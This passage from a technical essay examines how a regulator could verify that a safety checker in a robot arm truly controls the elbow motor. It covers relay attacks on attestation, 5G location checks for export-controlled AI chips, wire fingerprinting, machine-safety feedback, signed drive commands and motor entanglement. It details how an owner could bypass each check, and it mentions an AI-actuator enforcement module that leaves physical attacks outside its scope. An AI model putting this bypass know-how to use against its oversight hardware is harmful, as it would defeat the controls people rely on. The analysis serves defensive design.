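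The error rates are much less encouraging, since a 95% limit rejects about one honest run in twenty. The TPM's times also fell into separate groups 4 milliseconds apart, probably because of operating system scheduling. In the paper's printed sample, 46 of 398 runs were 4 or 8 milliseconds slower than the main group, and the threshold would have rejected all of them. Fink and colleagues acknowledged that false alarms were likely but did not measure their frequency. They timed the TPM and the smart card separately, and did not test the complete exchange or an actual relay.

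*SYNERGÍA* (Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues, 2022) adds that this approach needs statistics for each type of hardware and stable conditions, with unnecessary services suspended during the test. A factory could probably meet those conditions more easily on a dedicated checker chip than on a general-purpose computer.

### Taking the signature out of the timed part

TPM signatures have not become much faster. Sakurai cites 2025 measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a report from a separate TPM chip and 300 for one from a virtual TPM, which imitates the chip in software. The improvement has come from timing something other than the signature.

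Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018), in *ProximiTEE*, worked with Intel SGX, a processor feature that runs a program in an enclave, a protected area that the operating system cannot read or change. They attach a small trusted device to the computer's USB port. Puddu gives the full procedure in a doctoral thesis:

1. The remote verifier opens an encrypted connection to the USB device, whose public key it knows.
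2. The device attests the enclave in the ordinary way, signature included, and sets up an encrypted channel to it. Nobody times this step.
3. The device sends a random number r through the channel, and the enclave returns r + 1. The device times 50 such exchanges.
4. If at least 30% of the replies arrive within 186 microseconds, the enclave passes, and the verifier communicates with it through the device.
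5. The device keeps repeating the timing test, and closes the connection if replies become too slow or someone unplugs it.

Adding one to a number takes almost no time, and only an enclave that holds the channel's key can do it correctly. For the relay test, the researchers connected a second computer by a one-metre network cable and gave it precomputed answers to simulate instant calculation. Local replies averaged 185 microseconds, and relayed replies averaged 264. From these measurements, the researchers calculated that an honest computer would fail about once in 43 million attempts and that a relay would succeed with probability 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴.

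The second figure applies only to the kind of relay they simulated. The second computer was a metre away, but light could travel almost 12 kilometres and back in the 79 microseconds between the two averages. Nearly all the extra delay came from network equipment and software, and an attacker with purpose-built hardware could presumably reduce it. As Puddu points out, timing also cannot detect an attacker who has extracted a valid attestation key and imitates the enclave locally.

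A checker chip could answer fast challenges in the same way, since its designer controls the firmware. The trusted device is the difficulty, because Puddu assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the target computer and excludes custom wiring that connects the device to several computers. A factory owner has physical access, and could plug the device into the bench checker and pass every test with genuine responses. The method suits a suspected owner only if an inspector brings the device, connects it to the checker and takes it away afterwards, and the result then covers only the visit.

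De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues raise the more basic objection that distance does not identify a device if several are in range. They propose using the visitor's fingerprint as the challenge because it is hard to forward. The verifier scans the visitor's finger and uses the print to hide a random number. The visitor then touches a sensor on the device, and only the chip wired to that sensor receives the print, recovers the number and signs it. If the verifier is far away, the visitor can carry a second device, already identified, to take the first scan. An inspector could use this method to learn which chip is connected to the sensor on the arm, but it assumes the hardware has not been altered, so it does not cover an owner who has rewired the sensor.

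### How much slack a network leaves

Location checks over a network are harder because honest replies vary more. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI chips under export control. The adversary is an operator who owns the chip and wants to run it outside an approved region, which is closer to the arm's situation than most work is.

One proposal would put a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a circuit that can halt computation in the same package as the processor. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. The verifier sends a nonce through the cell, and the chip returns an encrypted reply that includes the cell's identity. The verifier compares this identity with the carrier's records and checks the round-trip time. If both checks pass, it sends a lease, which is a signed permission to keep computing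 for a short period.

The verifier has to accept nearly all honest replies, so it sets its limit T at a level that only one in a thousand exceeds. An attacker whose relayed reply would otherwise be as fast as the fastest honest one, Tₘᵢₙ, can use the rest of the time for a relay of length

d = w × (T − Tₘᵢₙ) / 2

where w is the speed of light in optical fibre, about two-thirds of v. Each millisecond of slack hides about 100 kilometres of fibre.

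In simulations of ordinary 5G, the fastest honest reply took 17.11 milliseconds and the limit was 56.40 milliseconds, which left enough time for a relay of 3,928 kilometres. A low-latency 5G service cut the spare time to 2.60 milliseconds, enough for 260 kilometres. With that service, the verifier rejected 27% of replies relayed across 150 kilometres and all of those relayed across 300 kilometres or more. On ordinary 5G, it almost never detected a relay of up to 1,000 kilometres, because a device has to wait for its turn to transmit, and a reply that arrives a few milliseconds late can often still be sent in the same turn.

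A strict limit also makes some honest devices fail. If the verifier rejects one honest reply in a thousand, a device it checks every minute would fail by chance about every 17 hours. An earlier design for AI chips erased the chip's key after a failure. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated replies, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, a chip that fails a check loses at most one lease period of use. The verifier flags a chip only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. This rule flagged none of the honest chips, 14 of the 20 relayed over 50 kilometres, and all 20 relayed over 100 kilometres.

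These figures come from simulations with one chip per cell and no other traffic. Rajaraman and colleagues do not claim that the figures hold for a real cell, and they have not simulated the check against the carrier's records. They leave open how to calibrate the limit without interference from the owner, and they assume a tamper-resistant package.

An accuracy of a few hundred kilometres may be enough to show that an AI chip has left an approved country, but it cannot show whether a checker is in an arm or on a bench in the next room. To tell these apart, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say, the device would need a secure wired connection between its root of trust and an ultra-wideband radio, which can time signals very precisely. Limiting the distance to 30 centimetres requires a timing slack of no more than 2 nanoseconds.

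### Binding two reports to one machine

If a machine contains two components that can attest, platform binding lets the verifier require evidence that both are in that machine.

After a timing test has placed the computer in the right data centre, the system of Ozga and colleagues uses a secret number to check that the enclave and the TPM are in the same computer. As the computer starts, the enclave generates the number at random and mixes it into the registers of the local TPM. It then stores the expected register values in a file that only the same enclave on the same processor can decrypt. Later, the enclave requests a TPM report and compares the values. A TPM elsewhere never received the number, so its report does not match. Ozga and colleagues proved with an automated tool that the protocol resists the cuckoo attack if nobody attacks the hardware.

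The timing test is the looser part. Their sample policy accepts a delay of 2 milliseconds from a trusted beacon in the data centre, but they cite 264 microseconds as typical within one network. By the 5G formula, the difference would allow about 170 kilometres of extra fibre between the beacon and the device.

Data Center Execution Assurance, the defence that Rezabek and colleagues propose against proxy attacks, uses two roots of trust with different guarantors. The processor's maker guarantees one, and the cloud provider guarantees the other through a certificate for the host's TPM, which may be physical or virtual. A check involves these steps:

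1. As the customer's protected virtual machine starts, the processor and the TPM each record hashes of its firmware, operating system and settings.
2. The processor signs a report of its hashes, and the TPM signs a report of its own.
3. The customer checks the first signature against the processor maker's certificates and the second against the cloud provider's.
4. The customer compares the hashes that should correspond. One processor register can correspond to several TPM registers, so the software may have to combine the TPM's values first.

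Two machines that start identical software could have identical hashes, so matching hashes are not enough to link the processor's report to the TPM's. In the design Sakurai describes, the processor's report also authenticates the TPM's signing key, which links the two reports. Rezabek and colleagues formally proved that their protocol ties the work to its location even if the host's software is malicious, and tested it on Intel machines in Google's cloud.

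The proof relies on the cloud provider to keep the machines physically secure and to certify only TPMs in its data centres. For the arm, the factory owner would fill that role. The owner could certify the bench's second chip as easily as the arm's, or move both chips to the bench together. The design would suit the arm only if whoever wanted to exceed the limits didn't control the building, for example if a contract manufacturer ran the arm for a client who wanted to exceed them.

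*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) aims to show that an enclave and the ordinary program that calls it are on the same machine. The verifier sends a nonce to the enclave, which passes it through the program to a trusted background service. The service obtains a TPM report on the start-up software and hashes the program's code together with the nonce. It also has a second enclave encrypt the nonce with a key derived from the processor it runs on. The first enclave derives its own key and encrypts the same nonce. An enclave on another machine would derive a different key, so if the results match, both enclaves are on one processor, and the first enclave sends the evidence to the verifier.

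Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to verify that it resists relay attacks. They trust the operating system's kernel and the background service, and exclude attacks that move the TPM to another machine. These assumptions don't suit a machine whose owner is under suspicion. The method also works only within a processor. The arm's checker and its motor drive are separate chips, so a key derived from one of them can't be used to check the cable between them.

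### An organisation's endorsement

TEE Anchor, the defence in Sakurai's paper, needs no second chip. It relies on a unique identifier that the maker assigns to each processor:

1. An administrator at the organisation that runs the machine reads the identifier from evidence that the processor's maker has signed.
2. The organisation puts the identifier in a certificate, signs it and publishes it.
3. A verifier carries out ordinary attestation and extracts the identifier from the evidence.
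4. It compares this identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate, and rejects the machine if they differ.
5. When the organisation sells or retires the machine, it revokes the certificate.

This comparison prevents an attacker from combining their own machine's report with a respectable organisation's certificate. It works even if the attacker has extracted their machine's attestation key, because the maker's certificates tie that key to the wrong identifier. On Intel's current technology, it added about 5 milliseconds to a verification.

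Sakurai assumes that the organisation keeps the attacker from physically reaching its machines. An endorsement from the arm's owner would therefore add nothing. The regulator or an independent inspector could instead sign a certificate stating that checker 4711 is in arm 12. This would be a form of Parno's repair and, like it, would remain valid after someone moved the chip to the bench.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes as a costlier alternative, is better suited to participants who distrust one another. Several independent organisations keep a shared registry of processors and their physical locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and measures such as having members witness the installation in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags. For the arm, a witnessed installation with a tag that breaks on removal would be stronger evidence than any certificate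 the owner could issue, though how strong would depend on how hard it is to move the tag intact.

### The right cabinet and the wrong cable

Suppose the regulator uses the best of these methods. An inspector has watched a technician install the checker and has fixed a trusted radio beacon to the arm's frame. The checker answers the beacon within 2 nanoseconds of the expected time, so it is within 30 centimetres of the beacon, and its identifier matches the inspector's certificate. The owner can no longer pass the test by using a checker on a bench or relaying challenges to one elsewhere.

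The owner can still connect the motor drive to another controller, as on arm B. The checker has not moved, so its replies arrive on time and its identifier matches. The regulator has good evidence that the checker is in the arm, but no new evidence that it controls the elbow motor.

A lease does not solve this problem either. In the 5G design, an expired lease halts an AI chip because the circuit that enforces the lease is in the same package as the processor. On the arm, an expired lease could stop the checker from approving commands, but a motor that takes commands from another controller would keep turning.

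## Can the connection between checker and motor be monitored?

An attestation report could cover the wiring if the checker could measure it. Two existing methods might make this possible. Computer-security researchers have built circuits that identify an individual wire and detect when someone alters it. Machine-safety engineers have the drive and its relays send back signals confirming that they switched off when commanded.

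On the robot arm, the connection has two parts to monitor. A low-voltage wire carries commands from the checker's output pins to the motor drive, and a cable carries power from the drive to the elbow motor. The power cable is much harder to monitor.

### The fingerprint of a wire

A wire's impedance is its opposition to a changing signal. It depends on the wire's width, surroundings and insulating material, none of which is perfectly uniform, so impedance varies slightly along the wire. Wherever it changes, part of a passing pulse reflects back to the sender, and the delay gives the distance to the change. Engineers have long used this technique, called time-domain reflectometry, to find breaks in telephone lines.

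In *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture*, Xu, Mauldin and colleagues (2020) present DIVOT ("detecting impedance variations of transmission-lines"), which uses the whole pattern of reflections as a fingerprint. They argue that nobody can predict or reproduce the pattern, and that a tap, a splice or an added chip alters it.

The reflections may be weaker than the electrical noise, and laboratory instruments that can measure them are too bulky to build into a chip. DIVOT gets round this with a very simple circuit and a great deal of repetition:

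1. The circuit uses the edges of the ordinary data signal, where a 1 changes to a 0, as its test pulses. It ignores the opposite edges, because their reflections would cancel the ones it wants. The data traffic continues undisturbed.
2. A comparator checks whether the returning voltage is above a reference voltage, and outputs 1 or 0. Noise makes the answer vary from one pulse to the next.
3. The circuit repeats the comparison many times and counts the 1s. From their share, p, it calculates the voltage.
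4. It then samples about 11 picoseconds later and repeats the process. Each such step corresponds to 0.84 millimetres of wire.
5. It compares the finished pattern with one that it stored when the device was made or installed.

The calculation in the third step is

V = V_ref + CDF⁻¹(p)

where V_ref is the reference voltage and CDF is the cumulative distribution of the noise. If half the answers are 1, the returning voltage equals the reference. If more than half are, it is higher, and the known spread of the noise gives the difference. This works only over a narrow range of voltages, so DIVOT also varies the reference to widen it.

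To compare a new pattern y with the stored pattern x, Xu and colleagues use two formulas:

S = Σ x(n) y(n)

E(n) = [x(n) − y(n)]²

Here n is the position along the wire. S measures how alike the two patterns are overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. A peak in E(n) shows where they differ. The stored pattern doesn't need to be secret, because an attacker who reads it still cannot make a wire that matches.

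### What the prototype showed

The prototype monitored a single line on a circuit board. Xu and colleagues used six such lines, each 25 centimetres long, and measured them 8,192 times. A check took no more than 50 microseconds.

A recogniser of this kind can reject the right wire or accept a wrong one. A stricter match threshold causes more wrong rejections and fewer wrong acceptances. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the two mistakes are equally common. At room temperature it was below 0.06%. When the temperature swung between 23 and 75 degrees Celsius, the false-positive rate rose to 0.14%, and shaking the board at up to 50 hertz raised the equal error rate to as much as 0.27%. A fast digital circuit running nearby made no difference.

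These are good figures for a single check, but a checker that ran one every 50 microseconds would run 20,000 a second. At an error rate of 0.06%, about 12 of those would wrongly fail. The checker could wait for several failures in a row before raising an alarm. That would help a lot if the errors were independent, but errors caused by the vibration of a working robot arm probably aren't. Xu and colleagues expect monitoring several wires at once to cut the errors sharply, but have not tested this.

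The error rates also describe how well DIVOT distinguishes one line from another, not how well it detects a change to the right line. To demonstrate that, Xu and colleagues replaced the chip at the far end with another of the same model, soldered on a wire, and held a magnetic probe near the line without touching it. All three produced patterns clearly different from that of an untouched line, and the soldered wire's effect on the pattern remained after they removed it. The paper gives no rate of missed or false alarms for tampering, and the demonstrations do not include unplugging a connector and plugging it back in, which a factory technician would be most likely to do.

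### From a circuit board to a vehicle

The arm's command wire could be a few centimetres long if the checker and the drive share a board, or several metres if they are in separate cabinets. Cables have fingerprints, as board traces do. *Transmission Line Identification Via Impedance Inhomogeneity Pattern* (Wei and Huang, 2019) reports identifying a coaxial cable as short as 2 centimetres with an equal error rate below 0.1%, though this required an expensive laboratory instrument. *Introducing DIVOT* (Wei and Yang, 2022) describes a follow-up project on the connections inside computers.

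The test most similar to monitoring the arm's command wire was done on a car. In *CAN Radar*, Rumez, Dürrwang and colleagues (2019) sent 3-nanosecond pulses along a real vehicle's controller area network, the shared cable over which a car's control units exchange messages. They recorded 300 reference measurements with seven units connected, then attached an eighth device. The reflections changed immediately and showed the device to be 9.8 metres away, within a few centimetres of its true position. The method also works when the network is silent, so it can find a device that only listens. Rumez and colleagues suggest using it on industrial networks such as Profibus and CANopen, which motor drives commonly use, and at vehicle inspections to find illegal tuning devices, which are similar to the bypass at the arm's elbow.

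The test conditions were favorable, however. All the units were unpowered during the reference tests, in which the researchers disconnected them one at a time. One reading was only 0.037 against a threshold of zero, which the paper describes as close to the detection limit. Averaging too few measurements caused false alarms. Messages on the network can also overlap the pulses, so in a moving car the measurement would have to fit into the gaps between messages.

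*CAN-LOC* (2021), which instead analyses the voltages of ordinary messages, also objects that reflectometry can find an added unit but cannot detect the replacement of one unit with another. Xu and colleagues did detect a replaced chip, even one of the same model. The results may differ simply because of scale. A 3-nanosecond pulse is about 60 centimetres long on the wire, while DIVOT sampled a short, fixed line at intervals of less than a millimetre. If so, the closer the checker is to the drive, the better it can recognise the drive's input chip.

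### The motor cable

Engineers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have studied power cables to motors because nuclear plants need to know whether their old cables are still in good condition. In *Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE) of Cable Anomalies*, Glass, Sriraman and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of reflectometry on a 27-metre cable to a 480-volt motor. One works only when the cable's power is off. The other, spread-spectrum reflectometry, sends a coded signal that resembles noise and detects its echo, so it can work while the cable carries power.

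In the test of most interest to a regulator, the engineers compared traces from the cable with the motor attached and with it disconnected. The results were discouraging. The traces differed only near the motor end on a shielded cable and did not differ at all on an unshielded one. On a similar, longer cable, the spread-spectrum method clearly showed a short circuit between two conductors but missed all three faults to ground that the engineers introduced.

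The equipment has improved since then. *Reducing Cable Failure Risk through Online Condition Monitoring* (Fifield, Glass and colleagues, 2026) describes a clamp that fits around a live cable and protects the instrument from the cable's voltage. It also describes a compact circuit that matches a laboratory instrument on a 61-metre cable at 480 volts. Live cables showed extra reflections from the circuitry upstream, but the engineers could subtract these.

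Interpreting the traces automatically is harder. Some machine-learning models were very accurate on cables like those they had trained on, but much less accurate when the damage was in a new location. When PNNL (2026) extended the models to cables of different lengths, accuracy fell below 50% with one method and to between 22% and 61% with another. This matters less for the arm than for a power plant, because a checker has only one cable to monitor and can learn its normal trace.

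In the 2022 tests, the cable ran to the motor from a circuit breaker. The elbow's cable comes from a switching power stage, which produces far more electrical noise. According to the trade site Motion Control Tips, a drive for a 480-volt motor sends it square steps of about 650 volts even at low speed, and the steep edges of these steps cause reflections and interference. Glass and colleagues used test signals below 5 volts. Their clamp blocks the mains frequency and passes frequencies from 1 to 500 megahertz, and some of the noise from a drive's edges could well fall in that band.

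The elbow also bends the motor cable as it turns, and Rumez and colleagues list cable movement, along with temperature, among the things that shift the reference pattern. It would probably be best to measure the cable only when the arm is parked in a fixed position with the drive's pulses blocked. That removes the switching noise and most of the movement, but the cable is not monitored whenever the elbow is turning.

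### Feedback in industrial machines

Machine builders can check a connection more cheaply by sending a signal through it and checking what comes back. *Machine Safety Basics* (Woller, 2024) describes test pulses, which are brief drops in a signal's voltage that follow a set pattern. A safety module sends the pattern through a component such as an emergency-stop button and checks that it returns unchanged. If a wire has broken, or is touching another wire or the power supply, the returning pattern is wrong and the module puts the machine into a safe state.

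Relays and drives can report back too. A circuit in the handbook by Werner and colleagues stops a motor when someone opens a guard door. It switches the motor off in two ways. One is a contactor, a heavy relay that connects the drive to the mains. The other is the drive's "controller enable" input, without which the drive produces no pulses. The circuit works as follows:

1. The door opens and operates two position switches.
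2. The first switch cuts the current to the contactor's coil. The contactor drops out and disconnects the drive from the mains.
3. The second switch signals the machine's control computer, which withdraws the controller enable.
4. The computer checks that the two switches agree.
5. It also reads a *mirror contact* in the contactor. This is a small extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones so that it cannot close while any of them is still closed. If the main contacts have welded together, the mirror contact stays open.
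6. If anything disagrees, the computer keeps the controller enable off, and the motor cannot restart.

The controller enable in this circuit sends nothing back. If it fails, the only sign is that the motor keeps running when it should have stopped.

Engineers rate such checks by their *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that the check detects:

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

where λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of those that the check detects. Werner and colleagues give the mirror contact a coverage of 99%, and the enable, whose failure shows only in the machine's behaviour, 60%. They expect the contactor to fail dangerously about once in 521 years. With 99% coverage, an undetected dangerous failure comes about once in 52,000 years. With 60% it would be once in 1,300.

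Many drives have a built-in function called safe torque off, which prevents the drive from producing torque. In another of the handbook's circuits, the drive has two shut-off paths, the enable and the pulse blocking described earlier. Each path returns a status signal through the circuit that permits a restart, so if either path fails to switch off, the drive cannot restart.

A path the machine seldom uses may fail without anyone noticing, so the machine has to test it. Where testing would interrupt the work, the drive standard's maximum interval between tests ranges from a year to a day, depending on the reliability required. Werner and colleagues add that the test must not depend on an operator remembering it, and that a machine that misses a test must not run until it has passed one. This rule could apply unchanged to the arm's checker, provided a brake holds the elbow while the torque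 is off.

But this kind of feedback shows only that the checker can switch the drive off. That is less than the regulator wants to know, because the drive could still be taking its speed commands from somewhere else.

### When the owner supplies the feedback

All these circuits were built to catch random faults, and their figures come from the rates at which parts wear out. A coverage of 99% means that the check finds 99% of the ways the contactor is likely to fail by itself. The figure doesn't measure how likely the check is to catch an owner who deliberately moves a cable.

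Machine-safety engineers also use fault exclusion, an agreed assumption that a certain fault cannot happen. For example, Werner and colleagues let a designer exclude short circuits between conductors if the conductors are laid so that they cannot touch. This is sensible when nobody wants to damage the cable, but the assumption may fail if someone lays the conductors differently. The current draft of the standard (ISO, 2026) covers the conditions for such exclusions, and the equipment maker Phoenix Contact lists the influence of cybersecurity among the changes to the standard.

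The feedback is easy to imitate. A mirror contact is either open or closed, and a spare relay on the same control signal opens and closes in step with the real one. A piece of wire can return a test pulse, and making the pulse pattern unpredictable would not help because the wire returns whatever it receives. To prevent imitation, the reply would have to depend on something that only the genuine drive has, such as a secret key.

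A wire's fingerprint is better in this respect, since the owner cannot buy a second wire that matches. The weak point is calibration, because a technician who replaces a worn cable has to record a new pattern. If the owner can do that alone, the owner can alter the wiring before calibrating, and every later check will pass. The regulator would therefore want to authorise each calibration, and perhaps have an inspector present. DIVOT can fingerprint the line from both ends, so the drive could also check that it is still connected to the same checker. That helps only if the drive rejects commands when the check fails.

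### What the attestation report would gain

With either method, the checker's signed report would also include information about conditions outside the chip. For the command wire, the report could give the latest match with the stored pattern, the worst match since the previous report, and the date and authorisation of the last calibration. For the drive, it could give the result of the last shut-off test and any disagreement between commands and feedback.

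The history of readings is more useful than the latest one. If a technician moved the command wire for a night shift and put it back before morning, an ordinary report would not show the change, but the history would contain a run of failed matches. The technician could avoid this by switching the checker off first, so the report should also account for any time the checker had no power. A sealed cabinet would make it harder to move the wire or switch off the checker.

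How much a pass from the wire monitor should reassure the regulator depends on how people bypass checkers. Suppose a correctly connected arm always passes, an arm with an altered command wire always fails, and half of all bypasses leave that wire alone. A pass then doubles the odds that the arm is correctly connected, so a regulator who was 95% sure becomes about 97.4% sure. That modest gain would probably shrink, because owners who know about the monitor will choose a bypass it cannot detect.

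### A second feed

Two of the bypasses described earlier leave the monitored wire exactly as it was.

The owner might control the drive through another input, such as its maintenance panel. The checker's wire would still match its fingerprint, and the shut-off test would still pass, because the checker can block the pulses. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing a drive with only one command input and having the checker attest the drive's settings if the drive can report them reliably.

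The owner can also run the elbow motor from a second drive. The original drive then still passes all its tests, and if it needs a load, the owner can connect a spare motor to it.

Reflectometry on the original motor cable might detect the change, but in tests on an unshielded cable, Glass and colleagues could not tell whether a motor was there at all. Distinguishing a spare motor of the same type from the right one would presumably be harder still. Even a perfect measurement would show nothing beyond the end of the cable. To determine what is turning the elbow, the checker needs evidence from the elbow, such as its measured motion, or a motor that will not run on another drive's current.

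## Can a device be built so that its motor cannot run without the checker?

If an owner disconnects the checker from the robot arm, the elbow still works, because the drive and the cable contain everything the motor needs. A designer could change that by making the checker supply something the motor needs to run. Szabo called this entanglement. It can take the form of a mechanical linkage, for very small machines, or a firing sequence, for which his 2001 examples were nuclear explosives and car engines with digital timing.

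Szabo's test for a good design was economic: cutting the machine free should cost a thief too much to be worthwhile. The arm's owner already has the machine and only wants a faster elbow, so a bypass pays if

C < G

where C is the cost of the cheapest way to run the motor without the checker, including labour and the risk of being caught, and G is the value of the extra speed. Entanglement raises C. It does not make the checker's reports any better at distinguishing correct arms from bypassed ones, but it should make bypassed arms rarer. In Bayes' rule, this improves the regulator's prior odds.

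Giving the checker exclusive access to the motor is a weaker measure. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) places a rule-enforcing module between an AI system and a car's steering and brakes. The operating system lets only that module use the actuator ports, and a formal proof supports the claim that the AI cannot bypass it through software. The paper excludes physical attacks, such as a robot soldering the actuators' control circuits to the AI's output port, after which the steering would work without the module.

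### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons are probably the oldest deliberate case of entanglement. The US Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* defines a permissive action link as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists the people the link should stop: enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original reason for it.

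Designers attached the early links to a weapon's electrical circuitry. They then recognised that someone could wire around them, so they put later links deep inside the weapon. Some weapons also have an active protection system, which senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. Someone who tries to bypass the link should therefore end up with a weapon that doesn't work.

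The arm's designer can embed the lock instead of attaching it, as weapon designers did, but nuclear weapons have two other advantages that are harder to reproduce. First, a weapon's code comes from outside when someone authorises its use. The arm has to run all day without anyone entering codes, so any secret its checker supplies has to be in the owner's factory. Second, weapons have guards. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that coded devices *delay* unauthorised acts, which is useful if troops are on their way. No guards protect the arm from its owner, who can spend months trying to bypass the checker.

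### A checker that switches an enable line

In the simplest arrangement, the controller sends commands straight to the drive and the checker reads a copy. The checker holds a voltage on the drive's enable input and removes the voltage if a command exceeds a limit, so the motor loses torque. Suitable drives are easy to buy. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Servo drives simplify machine commissioning, safety certification* describes a Festo series with built-in safe torque off, in sizes from 350 watts to 12 kilowatts.

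This checker gives the motor only a steady enable voltage, which any suitable power supply can provide. The owner can bypass the checker by replacing one wire, which costs almost nothing and takes a few minutes. Feedback from the enable line would not prevent this, since the owner can imitate that too. A changing enable signal would be slightly better, but a cheap microcontroller could copy the pattern unless it depended on a secret key.

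### A drive that accepts only signed commands

The checker can use a secret key to attach a short cryptographic code to each command it approves, along with a counter that prevents replay. The drive ignores any command without a valid code. If an owner connects another controller to the drive's input, the motor does not move.

Many machines have no such protection. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) reports that many industrial field devices accept commands with weak or no authentication. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes devices that an attacker can insert into a servomotor's communication line to alter commands.

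Drives that support authenticated communication are already on sale, however. Rockwell Automation's *CIP Security protects critical communications in a Connected Enterprise* announced a security feature that restricts the company's controllers and Kinetix servo drives to communicating with trusted devices on a common type of factory network. Rockwell Automation's *CIP security policy* adds that devices can identify each other by certificates or by a key shared in advance, and that an "integrity only" setting rejects altered data and data from untrusted senders.

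These products protect a factory from intruders. The factory's own engineers presumably decide which devices to trust, so they could add a second controller. On the arm, the maker would have to fix the checker's key in the drive so that the owner could not change it. The maker would also have to protect the drive's firmware, because altered firmware could skip the test. ABB's *Digital future* describes drives that store keys in a secure enclave and use them to confirm that their firmware is an authentic ABB release.

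If the arm's drive had these features, it could also send the regulator a signed report that it accepts commands only from checker 4711. This would extend the evidence from the checker's output pins to the drive's microprocessor, two links further along the actuation path. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) describes a similar arrangement. It requires the software that drives an output device to have exclusive access to the device and to accept events only from the one application connected to it, and whoever deploys the system must be able to attest that software. In both designs, the evidence stops at the edge of a processor.

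Some research designs have the actuator's side check a calculation instead of a signature. Stabile, Lucia and colleagues (2024), in *A Verifiable Computing Scheme for Encrypted Control Systems*, consider a robot whose controller runs on someone else's cloud computer. At each step, the robot sends its real sensor readings mixed with decoys, all encrypted, and a verifier on the robot already has the right answers for the decoys. If any decoy's answer is wrong, the verifier detects the tampering. With d decoys per step, an attacker who alters the control program escapes detection for n steps with probability

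(1 / (d + 1))ⁿ

With one decoy, that chance is 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. Stabile and colleagues tested the scheme on a small wheeled robot. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) also places its verifier at the actuator. Both designs protect a robot from a remote computer, so neither suits a device whose owner can remove the verifier.

The arm's owner has to replace the drive to get past signed commands, but a new drive is an ordinary purchase. Rockwell Automation's *Kinetix 5700* drives run both servo and induction motors with many types of position feedback, and Festo's *Electric servo drives* lists six standard networks that modern drives use to receive commands. A drive for an elbow probably costs between several hundred and a few thousand dollars, and a technician might need a day or two to install it and tune it to the motor.

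### A checker that generates the phase timing

The closest equivalent to Szabo's firing sequence is the timing of the currents in the motor's three windings. The drive has to vary these currents in step with the rotor, or the motor produces no useful torque. If the checker is part of the drive and generates this timing itself, the motor needs it for the timing as well as for permission to run.

The speed limit then becomes a limit on frequency. In a synchronous motor, a common type in robot arms, the rotor turns in step with the magnetic field, so

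f = p × N × ω / 360

where f is the number of current cycles per second, p is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, N is the gear ratio and ω is the elbow's speed in degrees per second. With four pole pairs and a gear ratio of 100, the limit of 90 degrees per second corresponds to 100 cycles per second. A checker that never generates a higher frequency cannot drive the elbow faster than that. The drive can then no longer turn an approved command into pulses for a faster one. The maintenance panel also stops being a second source of commands, provided every input has to go through the checker.

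But the timing isn't secret, because any suitable drive can work it out from the rotor's position. Hobbyists already substitute one type of drive for another; according to avdweb's *motor controller* page, some speed controllers for model aircraft can run e-bikes. The owner therefore still has to replace the drive, at about the same price as before. Phase timing leaves fewer ways to misuse the original drive than signed commands do, but it doesn't stop the owner from buying another.

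To make a new drive useless, the designer has to put part of the lock inside the motor. The patent *Motor/controller authentication system* (2024), which began as an application from the chip maker STMicroelectronics (2023), describes this mainly for vehicles. One version puts a small processor in the motor's housing, along with an electronic switch for each of the three windings. The switches connect the windings to the power cable only after the processor and the external controller have authenticated each other. They can authenticate over a separate wire or by varying the voltage on the power cable. Another version puts the whole inverter in the housing, where it receives encrypted commands.

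If the version with switches authenticates only at start-up, an owner of the arm might let the genuine drive close the switches and then move the cable to another drive. Repeating the authentication while the motor runs would help. The version with the inverter inside avoids this problem because a foreign drive can't produce the encrypted commands.

With either version, the owner has to replace the motor or open its housing and rewire it to bypass the checker. If the motor is a standard size, replacing it may cost little more than replacing the drive. If the maker designed it for that joint, the owner may need a custom motor, and will have to dismantle the elbow and recalibrate it afterwards. The original motor could still be connected to its checker on a bench, authenticating normally.

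### Spreading the dependence

Srimokla and Petrie apply the principle to several parts of their DNA synthesizer: the controller's main chip (which stores its logic in encrypted form), the pumps and valves, and the reagent cartridges. A bypass has to deal with all of them, so C is closer to the sum of their prices than to the price of the cheapest one.

The cartridges are especially useful because the machine uses them up, so an owner who had bypassed everything else would still need a continuing supply of altered ones. Each has a chip that signs every dispense, like the chips in inkjet cartridges, and a counter that only goes up, so nobody can refill a cartridge and reuse its chip. The designers also suggest linking the cartridge's identity to the machine's tamper sensors, so that opening the enclosure invalidates that identity.

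A robot arm has no comparable consumable, but its designer could make the drive, the motor and the encoder all depend on the checker. For example, the encoder could encrypt its position readings so that only the checker can read them. Someone who swapped in another drive would then also have to replace the encoder, or estimate the rotor's position from the motor's currents and voltages, which works less well at low speed.

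### Replacement parts and repair

The availability of standard parts limits what these designs can achieve. If an arm without a checker sells for $40,000, no design can make C much higher than $40,000. Srimokla and Petrie likewise say their design matters only if regulated machines become the easiest option. Entanglement therefore works best where unregulated machines are scarce or the gain from a bypass is small. A factory that would earn an extra $5,000 a year from a faster elbow may not rebuild a joint to get it, but would do so if it only had to move a wire.

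The features that block a bypass also block ordinary repairs. One of the patent's stated aims is to keep unsuitable or counterfeit replacement parts out of vehicles, but a motor that rejects unknown controllers would reject one fitted by an independent repairer as well as one fitted to bypass the checker. Owners could come to depend on one supplier for parts, and lose the use of their machines if that supplier went out of business.

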